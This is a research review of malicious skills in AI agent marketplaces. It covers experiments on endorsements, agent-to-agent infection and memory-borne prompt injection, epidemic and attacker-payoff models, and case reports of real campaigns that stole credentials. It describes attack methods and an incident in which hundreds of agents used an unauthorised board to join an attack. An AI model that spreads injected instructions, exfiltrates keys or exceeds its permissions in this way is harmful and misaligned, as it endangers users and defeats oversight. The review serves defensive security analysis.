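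An agent's decision to install a skill can depend heavily on whether another skill has endorsed it. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) offered five models a harmful skill to install, with 401 trials per model in each condition. Without an endorsement, the models installed it in 1.10% of trials on average. When a separate security-review skill had first endorsed it, the average rose to 83.89%. With the endorsement, four of the models installed it in more than 96% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 installed it in 25.19%. The sandbox gave the endorsement to every agent in that condition, so the results estimate the effect of a recommendation but not how often agents encounter one.

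Whether users keep a malicious skill installed matters less to the attacker if the harm persists after the skill is removed. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that changed an agent's configuration, including attacks delivered by a skill. In all 90 persistence trials, the change remained after five restarts. Uninstalling the skill would not by itself reverse such a change, so a user who tries a skill briefly and deletes it may remain compromised.

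### The same average with a different risk

Two hypothetical marketplaces each have 1,000 agents and one malicious skill. In the first, each agent has a 1% chance of installing the skill, independently of the others. In the second, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 agents install it and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of victims is 10 in both.

In the first marketplace, the number of compromised agents is usually close to 10 and exceeds 20 less than one time in 500. In the second, it has a 1% chance of being 1,000 and is otherwise zero. A response team that can clean 50 agents a day will almost certainly finish within a day in the first marketplace. In the second, the team usually has nothing to do, but if the 1,000 agents are compromised, it needs 20 days, during which the attacker still controls the agents it has not yet cleaned.

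An attacker who earns $1 per install and cares only about the average payoff would value both opportunities at $10. But the two affect defenders differently, so a model of the attacker's payoff can't also measure systemic risk.

Real marketplaces presumably lie between these extremes. If n agents each install the skill with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the standard deviation of the number of victims is

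√( n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

With 1,000 agents and a 1% probability, the standard deviation is about 3 victims when the correlation ρ is 0 and about 99 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.1 gives about 32, ten times the figure for ρ = 0. As the number of agents grows, the independent part of the variation shrinks relative to that number, but the correlated part doesn't.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve System economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make the same argument about AI agents that depend on one underlying model. They compare a fault in that model to a shock that hits every bank at once. A bank can reduce its exposure to individual borrowers by lending to more of them, but not its exposure to something that affects them all. Likewise, adding agents doesn't reduce the risk from a component they all use. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are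 illustrative, but this result follows from the structure of the problem rather than the particular values.

Agents' installs are likely to be correlated because many agents search in the same way. Two agents that send the same request to the same ranking system receive the same first result. More developers may adopt a common search method to save money. *SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard two-step search with a method in which the agent's own language model repeatedly rewrites the query. The standard search performed about as well on 89 tasks and cut total spending per trial from $51.30 to $27.54. If many developers adopt the cheaper search with the same settings, a skill that ranks at the top for one agent will do so for many.

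Popularity has a similar effect when agents prefer skills with many installs, as the find-skills instructions tell them to. A malicious update to an established skill can produce even stronger correlation, because everyone who accepts the update has already chosen the skill. Estimating ρ would require records of which agents installed which skills and when, but marketplace counters show only totals.

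### When one compromised agent compromises others

Correlated installs can harm many agents even if no agent infects another, but infection between agents adds more victims. Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number, which for agents is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If the number is 0.5, one infection leads on average to 0.5 more, then 0.25, and so on, for an average total of two including the first. If it is above 1, infections can multiply until the attack runs out of agents to reach or something slows it down.

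Zhang and colleagues measured one component of this number. They ran OpenClaw agents on an isolated network and tested whether one infected agent could infect another through a web page, a malicious skill or a direct message. An attempt counted as a success only if the infection persisted, carried out a harmful action and passed itself on. Over 2,250 trials with five language models, the success rate was 63%, ranging from 84% with Minimax-M2.5 to 40% with Kimi-K2.5. Skills were the most successful route, at 82% across the models.

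To project these results onto 40,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle. While all other agents are uninfected, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle with Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 with Kimi-K2.5.

Zhang and colleagues label these figures R₀, the usual symbol for a reproduction number, but the figures cover only one cycle. An infected agent with a 5% chance of recovering in each cycle stays infected for 20 cycles on average and can infect others throughout. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the ratio of infection to recovery, which determines whether the outbreak lasts, is about 32 for Minimax-M2.5 and 21 for Kimi-K2.5.

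The long-run result comes from a standard model in which recovered agents can catch the infection again. Let I be the share of agents infected, β the infection rate and γ the recovery rate. New infections occur at rate βI(1 − I), because infected agents can infect only the uninfected share, and recoveries occur at rate γI. The infected share stops changing when the two are equal:

β(1 − I) = γ, so I = 1 − γ/β

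The model runs in continuous time, so Zhang and colleagues convert the per-cycle figures to continuous rates. With k contacts, success rate s and recovery probability g per cycle, they set β = ln(1 + ks) and γ = −ln(1 − g). At 5% recovery per cycle, γ is 0.051. For Minimax-M2.5, β is ln 5.2, or 1.65, and I is about 97%. For Kimi-K2.5, β is ln 3, or 1.10, and I is about 95%.

| Success rate used | New infections per cycle | Infected share at 5% recovery | Infected share at 50% recovery |
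|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5, 0.84 | 4.2 | 97% | 58% |
| Average of five models, 0.63 | 3.15 | 96% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.5, 0.40 | 2.0 | 95% | 37% |

At 5% recovery, halving the success rate barely changes the outcome, because infection is much faster than recovery. The assumed contact and recovery rates therefore matter more than the measured success rates. Under the paper's conversion, an outbreak persists whenever ks, the number of contacts times the success rate, is greater than g/(1 − g), where g is the recovery rate. At 5% recovery that threshold is 0.053, which ks easily exceeds with five contacts, even for a very resistant model.

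Zhang and colleagues call five contacts per cycle conservative but don't derive the figure from observed traffic. If an agent instead had one suitable contact every ten cycles, the infected share under the same formula would be 36% for Minimax-M2.5, and the infection would die out with Kimi-K2.5. A cycle also has no fixed length. The projected outbreak with Minimax-M2.5 approaches its long-run level after seven or eight cycles, which could take an afternoon or several months.

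During each contact in the trials, the infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns. The success rate on the first attempt was 62% for Minimax-M2.5 and 22% for Kimi-K2.5. These first-attempt rates may be closer than the full-trial rates to what happens when real agents meet briefly in a busy chat.

Requiring a harmful action has the opposite effect. Some agents blocked the action but still passed on the infection, which spread in 55% of trials with Kimi-K2.5. Using 0.55 instead of 0.40 would raise the estimate of new infections per cycle from 2.0 to 2.75. Counting only visible damage could therefore underestimate the spread.

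The model leaves out the marketplace through which skills spread. On the skill route, an infected agent recommends a malicious skill on ClawHub to its peers, so every new infection depends on the same listing. If ClawHub removed that listing, this route would close for every infected agent at once. The agents already infected would still need cleaning, and at 5% recovery per cycle their number would take between 13 and 14 cycles to halve. The experimenters had installed skill packages in advance as part of the scripted set-up, so the 82% success rate is weak evidence about whether agents would find and choose such a skill themselves.

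### A few agents cause most of the spread

The AgentWorm projection gives every agent the same number of contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead simulates who exchanges files with whom. Each simulated person has a private assistant with a persistent memory. The assistants can't communicate directly, but a malicious instruction can enter one assistant's memory from a document, reappear in a document that assistant writes, and reach another assistant when its user asks it to read the new document. The instruction spreads through shared files rather than skills, so the study is more relevant to the pattern of spread than to its speed.

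In the largest simulations, groups of 30 assistants worked for up to 60 time steps, starting with three infected documents. The study ran three such groups with each of four models. Among the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody else, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders wrote documents that had more readers than any other assistant's in its run. In one run, a single document led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections, and it was still infecting new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it.

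Assistants that were infected early in a run went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Infections grew at a roughly constant pace of about one new assistant every two steps, without the explosive early growth of the AgentWorm model. According to the study, this was because of limited exposure. When a clean assistant read an infected document, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected.

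The reproduction number is an average, so it can hide how unevenly infections spread. Suppose that in one population every infected agent infects two others. In another, one agent in ten infects 20 and the rest infect none. The reproduction number is 2 in both. A single infection always spreads in the first population, but in the second it stops immediately nine times out of ten. If it reaches a prolific agent, it produces 20 more infections. Defenders can exploit this unevenness by checking the most widely shared files first, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends. By analogy, a marketplace with limited review time would start with the skills that the most agents use or recommend.

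The study also gives a rare indication of what an attack costs to develop. Its researchers used an AI agent to search for attack text that would survive repeated copying. The search took 4,002 test jobs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For Grok 4.6, they stopped after 571 jobs because of the expense, when about 20% of attacks were reaching a second assistant. They warn that this doesn't make Grok 4.6 immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage. In the payoff model, the search would add to c, the cost of publishing, but an attacker can spread that cost by reusing the result across many skills.

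*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) estimated how capabilities spread among agents using data from a public platform rather than a simulation. It analysed 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents during the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tracked mentions of 47 capabilities, such as trading or prompt injection, across its communities. It reported reproduction numbers of 2.33 for harmless capabilities, 3.53 for those with both good and bad uses, and 1.26 for risky ones.

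These numbers describe awareness, since an agent that mentions a tool may never have installed it, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula is R₀ = 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that mentioned a given type of capability, out of all the agents that mentioned any. The result is therefore above 1 whenever any agent mentions that type. For dual-use capabilities, f was 71.7%, which gives an R₀ of 3.53. The same f would give the same R₀ even if the agents had all started with similar instructions and never read one another's posts. The timing of the posts does suggest some real spread for harmless and dual-use capabilities, but for risky ones it was consistent with chance.

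### After the original skill is gone

In the payoff model, removing a listing ends the attacker's income from new victims. Wu and colleagues tested whether an infection could continue without the skill that started it. They studied coding agents that write their own tools, save them in a library and consult that library when they write new ones. The paper calls these pieces of code "skills", but they are not SKILL.md packages. The malicious code spreads when an agent uses an infected tool as an example and copies the harmful part into a new tool under a different name.

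The main test used six models and 153 software-repair tasks. Depending on the model, the agents wrote a new malicious tool in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the attacker had planted. Most of this copying depended on features the attacker added to encourage it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate was 41.8% with those features and 11.1% without them.

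Wu and colleagues then ran the agents through five rounds of tasks and withdrew the planted tools along the way. The infection persisted in three of the six models and died out in the others. Qwen3 had the highest remaining rate, and its agents still added malicious tools in 68% of fifth-round tasks. Withdrawing the planted tools came too late to stop the infection in that model because the agents' own copies had replaced them.

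The split suggests that the value of removal varies between agents. Where the infection dies out, faster removal deprives the attacker of future victims, as in the payoff model. Where it persists, the attacker continues to benefit after the listing is removed, and a blocklist entry for the original skill's name doesn't match the copies. A fixed warning in the agents' instructions reduced the rate of copying to 6.7% or less, so persistence also depends on how the operator sets up the agent. The experiment applies most directly to agents that learn from a shared library. An agent that never writes new skills would not spread the code this way.

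### Skills used together

Marketplaces usually review one skill at a time, but an agent may use several in the same task. Xie and colleagues studied skills that seem harmless alone but cause harm in combination. For example, one skill lists files and another changes permissions, and the agent uses the first skill's output to decide what the second should change. In tests of 150 such pairs, agents caused harm in at most 1.4% of trials on average when they had only one of the two skills. With both skills and a neutrally worded task, they caused harm in 33.6% of trials. The rate ranged by model from 0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% with DeepSeek-V4.

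To estimate how this risk grows, Xie and colleagues consider every sequence of skills that an agent might use. The risk of one sequence, r, is the chance that the agent follows it multiplied by the chance that it then causes harm. With N possible sequences and the same average risk for each, the chance that at least one causes harm is approximately

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

An agent with 10 skills has 90 ordered pairs, since each skill can come before any of the other nine. If r is 0.1%, R is 8.6%. With 20 skills there are 380 pairs, and R rises to 31.6%. Doubling the number of skills more than triples the risk, even though no individual skill has become more dangerous.

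Xie and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation and don't claim that real failures are independent. If a shared cause made all the sequences fail together every time, R would be only 0.1% however many there were. The average risk may also fall as an agent installs more skills, because the agent still uses only a few per task and most of the new pairs may never occur. The formula is most useful as a warning about the limits of review. ClawHub had 67,453 skills in June 2026, which form about 4.5 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test individually.

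### When a shared component becomes the best target

The number of agents can affect which target an attacker chooses, as well as how much harm the attack does. Nagaraj and Lee show that a component shared by many agents becomes a rational attacker's best target once the number of agents passes a threshold. This result requires the reward for a successful attack to grow in proportion to the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same. Stronger protection of the component raises the threshold, and so does a greater chance that investigators will identify and punish the attacker.

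In a simplified model, suppose that compromising a widely used skill would cost an attacker $10,000, including the expected penalty, and would bring in $1 for each agent that uses it. The attacker could instead publish an ordinary malicious skill for a profit of $79, as in the earlier example. Compromising the popular skill is more profitable only if more than 10,079 agents use it. If better account security raises the cost to $20,000, the threshold rises to 20,079 agents.

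Nagaraj and Lee mainly study a shared language model, and their conditions may not hold for a popular skill. If the daily removal rate rises with popularity as in the earlier example (0.05 plus 0.005 for each daily install), the expected number of installs before removal stays below 200, however popular the skill becomes. At $1 per install, the attacker would not expect to recover $10,000.

A malicious update to a skill with existing users could avoid this limit, because thousands of agents might accept it before anyone noticed. The threshold would then depend on how quickly updates reach users compared with how quickly the marketplace responds. Slower or staggered updates would reduce the attacker's payoff even if the marketplace took just as long to detect the attack, but they would also delay security fixes.

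Attackers also differ in what they want. Nagaraj and Lee contrast criminals, who may prefer many poorly protected targets, with states and saboteurs who care much less about cost. The latter might attack a shared component even when they expect to lose money. A long record of small, profit-seeking attacks would therefore be weak evidence about the chance of a large one.

### From simulated agents to deployed ones

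In all the experiments on spread, researchers either put malicious material in front of an agent or decide in advance which agents will exchange files. An attacker in the real world would have to find these conditions. The experiments can therefore measure how an agent responds to exposure, but not how often deployed agents are exposed. An agent with a 90% chance of passing on an infection poses little risk to other agents if it never communicates with them.

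Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested exposure and response separately. They found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a default network connection. In another experiment, they gave agents a record of unsafe work already in progress and told them to continue. Across four set-ups, the agents carried out harmful actions in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 5% or less on normal tasks. The researchers say these results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade, because no agent in the tests both discovered the connection and used it to influence another.

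Agents also tend to be more alike in simulations than in use. Every assistant in a *Share-Borne AI Virus* run used the same model, and Zhang and colleagues used OpenClaw's default settings for their main results. They expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and a person may notice a strange request. The recovery rate would probably change too. Users who hear about an outbreak may disconnect their agents, so a rate that starts at 5% may not stay there.

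Large groups of real agents have acted together in harmful ways. Wu, Ying and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. This happened during one company's evaluations and didn't involve a malicious marketplace skill. The agents might have learned about the board from one another, learned about it from shared task material, or found it independently. Only the first would count as spread between agents, so the count of participants isn't enough to calculate a reproduction number.

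## Case reports: malicious skills found in public marketplaces

Security researchers have been finding malicious skills published by real attackers since the start of 2026. Their reports supply values for some of the payoff model's assumptions, mainly the cost of publishing and the time before removal. They contain much less information about what the attackers earned.

### ClawHavoc

The best-documented campaign took place on ClawHub in January and February 2026. Koi (2026), a security company that audited the marketplace, named the campaign ClawHavoc. In *ClawHavoc*, Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus maker, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January, when an account called aslaep123 uploaded a bot for trading on the prediction market Polymarket. Mass uploads followed on 31 January. Antiy CERT attributes the skills to 12 accounts but hasn't established how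 their owners were connected. Koi judged that 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found came from a single campaign, because their methods were nearly identical.

The attackers needed almost nothing to publish their skills. Even ClawHub's requirement that GitHub accounts be at least a week old may have come too late to affect them, because a summary of Tal's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* lists it among the controls ClawHub introduced in response to malicious skills.

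Only the Mac malware has a known price. The skills delivered Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals can rent through Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attackers could spread this cost over many listings because they often uploaded the same idea again under a slightly different name. Koi's list includes more than 20 skills called "auto-updater" followed by a few random characters. Divided among 335 skills, a month's rent is $1.49 to $2.99 per skill, not far above the $1 assumed for publishing in the earlier example. The full cost would also include servers, the Windows malware and the attackers' time.

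The attackers got installs by imitating tools people were already looking for. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 34 as Polymarket bots, plus 29 whose names were misspellings of ClawHub. Antiy CERT found skills with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, probably written by AI, which made them look professional with little effort. Fortune (2026) reported that one fake trading tool reached ClawHub's front page.

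In the main campaign, the malware was an extra component that the skill's instructions called for, so installing the skill alone did not compromise the machine. Once the component ran, Atomic Stealer could collect saved passwords, browser data, documents, the keys for logging in to other machines, and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. A sandbox around the agent would not have protected a user who installed the component by hand. One of the six skills outside the main campaign used the agent's ambient authority more directly. It posed as a weather tool and sent away the file in which the agent kept its keys to paid AI services.

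### Why the counts differ

Totals for malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026 range from 341 to 1,184, because researchers counted different things on different days.

| Source | Date | Malicious skills | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | Skills on the marketplace during the audit, out of 2,857 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's upload history, including removed ones |
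| Koi | 16 February | 824 | All findings so far, as the marketplace grew past 10,700 skills |

If ClawHub removed a skill before the audit, only Antiy CERT could count it. Antiy CERT also had four more days of uploads to examine. Its figures don't show how much each difference contributed. Dividing 1,184 by the 2,857 skills in the audit would greatly overstate the share of malicious listings, since many of the 1,184 packages were not on the marketplace at the time.

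The totals for the largest account, hightower6eu, also conflict. Antiy CERT's timeline attributes to it 354 of the 386 malicious skills that seven accounts released on 31 January, but its table lists 677 packages for the account. Both numbers could be right if 354 covers only the burst at the end of January and 677 includes everything the account had uploaded by 5 February. Antiy CERT doesn't explain the difference, and some of the 677 could be repeat uploads of one skill. The timeline may also rest on somebody else's count, since Paul McCarty reported the same total of 386 in early February.

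### ClawHub's response

Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and sent ClawHub a list of skills to remove. The removals were complete by 3 February, according to a GitHub advisory published that day, so a typical skill from the 31 January wave was live for about three days. However, on 5 February Antiy CERT could still reach 60 packages from a single account, with a combined 14,285 downloads.

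Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, added a way for signed-in users to report skills. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported, according to The Hacker News. Antiy CERT gives the threshold as three. The rule doesn't need a reviewer, but it takes effect only after several people have noticed a problem, and someone with a few free accounts could use it to hide a competitor's legitimate skill. According to an AI-generated timeline in Antiy CERT's report, Steinberger appointed the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly as security representative on 3 or 4 February. ClawHub later added VirusTotal and ClawScan, and announced its partnership with Nvidia on 1 June.

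The attackers lost very little when a listing was removed. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill called clawhub that the marketplace removed on 3 February. A variant, clawdhub1, was still available and already had nearly 100 installs. In the payoff model, L for this publisher was little more than the effort of choosing a new name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the campaign's server still delivering malware through new skills more than three months after the disclosure.

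Neither Koi nor Antiy CERT reports what ClawHavoc earned. At the $5 median price that Nurmi and colleagues found for access to an infected computer, an attacker would need 200 victims to recover the $1,000 rent. That is 1.4% of the downloads of the 60 leftover packages alone. The comparison is loose, because one person can download a package several times and those packages may not all have delivered Atomic Stealer. An attacker who emptied one well-filled cryptocurrency wallet might recover the rent from a single victim.

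### The cloned skills on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker gained installs for harmless copies of popular skills and then made the copies malicious. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub user called karli-paperclip. On 2 July, the user registered a web address and created a GitHub organisation, both with names closely resembling those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The attacker then copied Paperclip's entire public source code, including its skills. Zenity Labs doesn't report what the campaign cost, but GitHub accounts and open-source code are free, so the attacker had to pay only for the web address and the servers, in addition to doing the work on the malware.

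The copies were useful because Paperclip's own developers had written the originals. They first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, when one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a credential stealer. By then the copies were on the site's list of trending skills, with the leading one in eighth place. By waiting, the attacker gave up six days of thefts in return for more visibility. Gatta and colleagues model the same choice for a seller who first builds a reputation and then cheats, but this attacker used Paperclip's work to build the reputation.

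The stealer searched more than 100 locations where developers keep credentials, including credentials for cloud services, databases and package registries. An attacker with a developer's registry credentials can publish under that developer's name, so one theft can enable another attack.

Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the skills had been listed for 28 days and malicious for 22. The same attacker put malware in two packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one, but some downloads of both continued until 26 July. The two hours and the 22 days aren't directly comparable, because the first is the time to detection and the second is the time to removal.

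According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users still have to delete installed copies by hand. Zenity's researchers found hundreds of empty package names that they believe attackers were keeping for later, which would make it even easier to replace a lost listing.

### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the cloned family, a total that adds up the counters of separate skills. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, an average of about 7,800 each. Six skills are unlikely to have become equally popular by coincidence, so most users probably installed the whole set together. Later in the campaign, individual counters stood at nearly 300,000. If the same pattern held, the 1.7 million represents about 300,000 installations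 of the set.

Even 300,000 can't be read as a number of people, because one user can install the set on several machines and automated systems install skills too. Anyone who installed the set before 11 July received a clean copy, which became dangerous only if it was updated. After that date, the theft began only if the agent followed the altered set-up guide or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. The attacker may also have inflated the counters, since 2,264 installs is a lot for a three-day-old organisation. However, skills.sh also misses users who keep their installer from reporting.

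The main unknown in the payoff model is therefore q, the share of installs that lead to a theft. At $5 per machine, thefts from 1% of 300,000 installs would give the attacker 3,000 machines worth $15,000 in total, while thefts from 0.01% would give 30 machines worth $150 in total. Cloud credentials stolen from developers could sell for far more than $5, but Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

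### A staged attack by a security firm

In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a skill to find out how many agents it could reach. AIR presented it as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The firm said the experiment took less than an hour to prepare, according to Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026).

AIR first submitted the skill to a popular GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, which gave an unknown skill the reputation other authors had earned. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner AIR tried had rated the skill safe, according to The Hacker News (2026).

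The skill's harmless payload sent the user's email address to AIR, and the firm says it counted roughly 26,000 agents this way. If the number is right, it is better evidence of compromise than an install counter, because each agent had to carry out the attacker's instruction before AIR could count it. The number of people affected could be smaller, since one person may run several agents.

In September 2026, Hoppe could still find the proposal, the maintainers' review and the skill itself on GitHub. His check confirms how AIR published the skill. The skill was still available for download three months after AIR had revealed what it was, so disclosure alone doesn't guarantee removal. The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, as do its claims that some of the agents ran on company accounts and that it could have taken full control of every agent. The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching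 its own managed skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of its report on the test.

The test changes the payoff calculation by treating installs as something an attacker can buy, whereas the earlier example fixed them at 10 a day. An attacker who can sell access to a machine for $5 makes a profit if advertising costs less than $5 per compromised agent. For 26,000 agents, the break-even budget would be $130,000, or $13,000 if AIR overstated its reach tenfold. Neither Hoppe nor The Hacker News gives the price of the Instagram campaign, which would show how realistic this is. A criminal would also have to worry about the payment records that advertising leaves.

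### A skill promoted to other agents on Moltbook

In the AgentWorm experiments, infected agents recommended a malicious skill to their peers. A real publisher tried to reach agents in a similar way on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, Somalkar and Regalado (2026) identified someone who published skills on ClawHub as 26medias and posed on Moltbook as an AI agent called BobVonNeumann. Both researchers work for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents.

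The scheme seems to have been cheap. It used two skills, two servers and a cryptocurrency token called BOB. The token dated from December 2024, before OpenClaw existed, so its creator can't have made it for this purpose. The researchers traced one payment, a transfer of 0.25 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain) from the token creator's wallet to a wallet that the servers used. This links the two wallets, but the money moved within the scheme, so the payment doesn't show whether the scheme was profitable.

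BobVonNeumann published a skill described as a marketplace for software services and promoted it in posts to other agents. The skill directed agents to save the private key of the user's Solana wallet in an unprotected file, buy BOB tokens, and send all payments through a server that the publisher controlled. BobVonNeumann also offered an apparently harmless image-generation skill, which may have served to make the account look trustworthy. The marketplace skill was still available when Somalkar and Regalado wrote about it on 17 February 2026.

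They observed the skill's instructions, its promotion on Moltbook, the servers and the connection between the wallets, but did not report how many agents had installed the skill. In SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*, Regalado went further, saying that the compromise spread from agent to agent without further human involvement and that the wallets' owners lost money. The article contains no count of infected agents and no figure for the losses, so both statements are better read as inferences from what the skill was designed to do.

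The available figures suggest a small operation. All BOB tokens together had a market value of about $2,400. This overstates what the publisher could have earned, because market value is the latest price times the number of tokens, and a large sale would lower the price. One of the two servers was offline, and the other offered no services. The case is good evidence that someone tried to sell to agents, but there is little evidence that any agent bought.

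### Later campaigns

Attackers continued to publish malicious skills after ClawHub introduced its scanners. Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the number of skills the security company ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. Some of the increase may be due to growth in the total number of skills available.

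Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the marketplace had not blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May, using ClawHavoc's method with a new server and a different stealer. A third was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March. This delay is hard to reconcile with a model in which detection leads promptly to removal. After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

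The other two skills earned money without stealing passwords. One, money-radar, gave advice on financial products and sent users to about 60 of them through its publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the products at any time after installation. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator bought tokens at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 doesn't say how much either scheme made.

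These schemes expose a gap in the privilege formula of Jamshidi and colleagues. A skill like money-radar needs no passwords and does little more than read a web page, so its privilege gain is close to zero. It can still bring in commission for as long as users follow its advice. Users also have little reason to complain, because someone who opens an account through a referral link may never notice a loss.

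Some attackers used skills as only one of several ways to distribute malware. In July 2026, the security company Island confirmed about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from one operation. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services. The operation had been distributing malware before it turned to AI tools. Island measured more than 14 million file downloads, but, like the install counts on skills.sh, this figure doesn't show how many victims there were.

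In November, AIR reported a campaign called TrojanPony. *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, dates its start to July. The attackers made copies of well-known skills that installed a password stealer on Windows. The copies kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect anything. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the attackers added words such as "improved" to the names. Five malicious repositories had 2,482 stars in total, some of which the researchers suspect were fake.

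AIR counted 487 affected repositories on 26 November, of which 413 were surviving forks, copies of a repository under other GitHub accounts. Forks can prolong an attack without further effort by the attacker, because they can stay online after the original is removed. Another 20 repositories belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen. The token gave them new places to publish, a benefit that price lists for stolen passwords don't include. At least one of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh when AIR made its count.

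Also in November, Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reported on findings by the security company Acronis. Some of the skills installed cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's computer to earn money for the attacker until someone removes them, even if the marketplace takes down the skill. Acronis's total may include skills that Koi or Antiy CERT had already found, so adding the three counts could count some skills more than once.

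### Evidence on proceeds

Koi, Antiy CERT, Zenity Labs and Unit 42 published the most detailed accounts of these campaigns, but none gives a figure for what any attacker took or any victim lost. Researchers can examine a skill, its server and its download counter from outside, but criminals sell stolen passwords elsewhere. A victim may never connect an emptied wallet with a skill installed weeks earlier. Help Net Security notes that stolen access can pass from the original thief to ransomware operators or spies. The skill's publisher may then earn only the resale price.

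ClawHavoc's server was still in use after three months, and TrojanPony had been running for at least four. This is indirect evidence that the attacks make money, since attackers who lost money every month would probably stop. But an attacker with costs this low can also afford to continue for a long time in the hope of one large theft, even if most listings earn nothing.

Most of the case reports come from companies that sell protection, and several promote a product alongside the findings. Koi, for example, introduced Clawdex, a tool that checks skills against its own list of malicious ones. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's software, so the confirmation of the ClawHavoc findings by its Unit 42 team isn't commercially independent. These companies have a reason to lead with the largest available number. There is much less reason to doubt that the skills were malicious, because McCarty and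 Antiy CERT traced ClawHavoc to the same server as Koi did, and the marketplaces removed the listings.

Case reports cover only attacks that someone noticed. Koi could group 335 skills into one campaign because they looked so similar, but a single, carefully made skill would leave no such pattern. The skills in case reports therefore probably stayed available for less time than malicious skills in general, which makes the attacks look less profitable than they are. Researchers also have little reason to write about a malicious skill that nobody installed, and leaving out these failures makes the attacks look more profitable.

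## Registry scans: how many skills are malicious and how long they stay listed

A registry scan starts with every listing researchers can collect, so unlike a case report, it can estimate what share of a marketplace is malicious. Published shares range from 0.16% to 1.9% when people check the suspicious skills by hand. Shares based on automatic flags alone range from about 4% to 47%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace.

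### Four scans

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community directories that index skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287 skills. They ran each flagged skill in a sealed test environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it read and which servers it contacted. Two researchers examined the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously in these runs and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless security tools, such as password managers.

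In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk (2026) examined 3,984 skills from a historical copy of ClawHub as of 3 February. Their detectors found a critical problem in 534, and the team confirmed 76 as malicious by hand before running out of time to review the rest.

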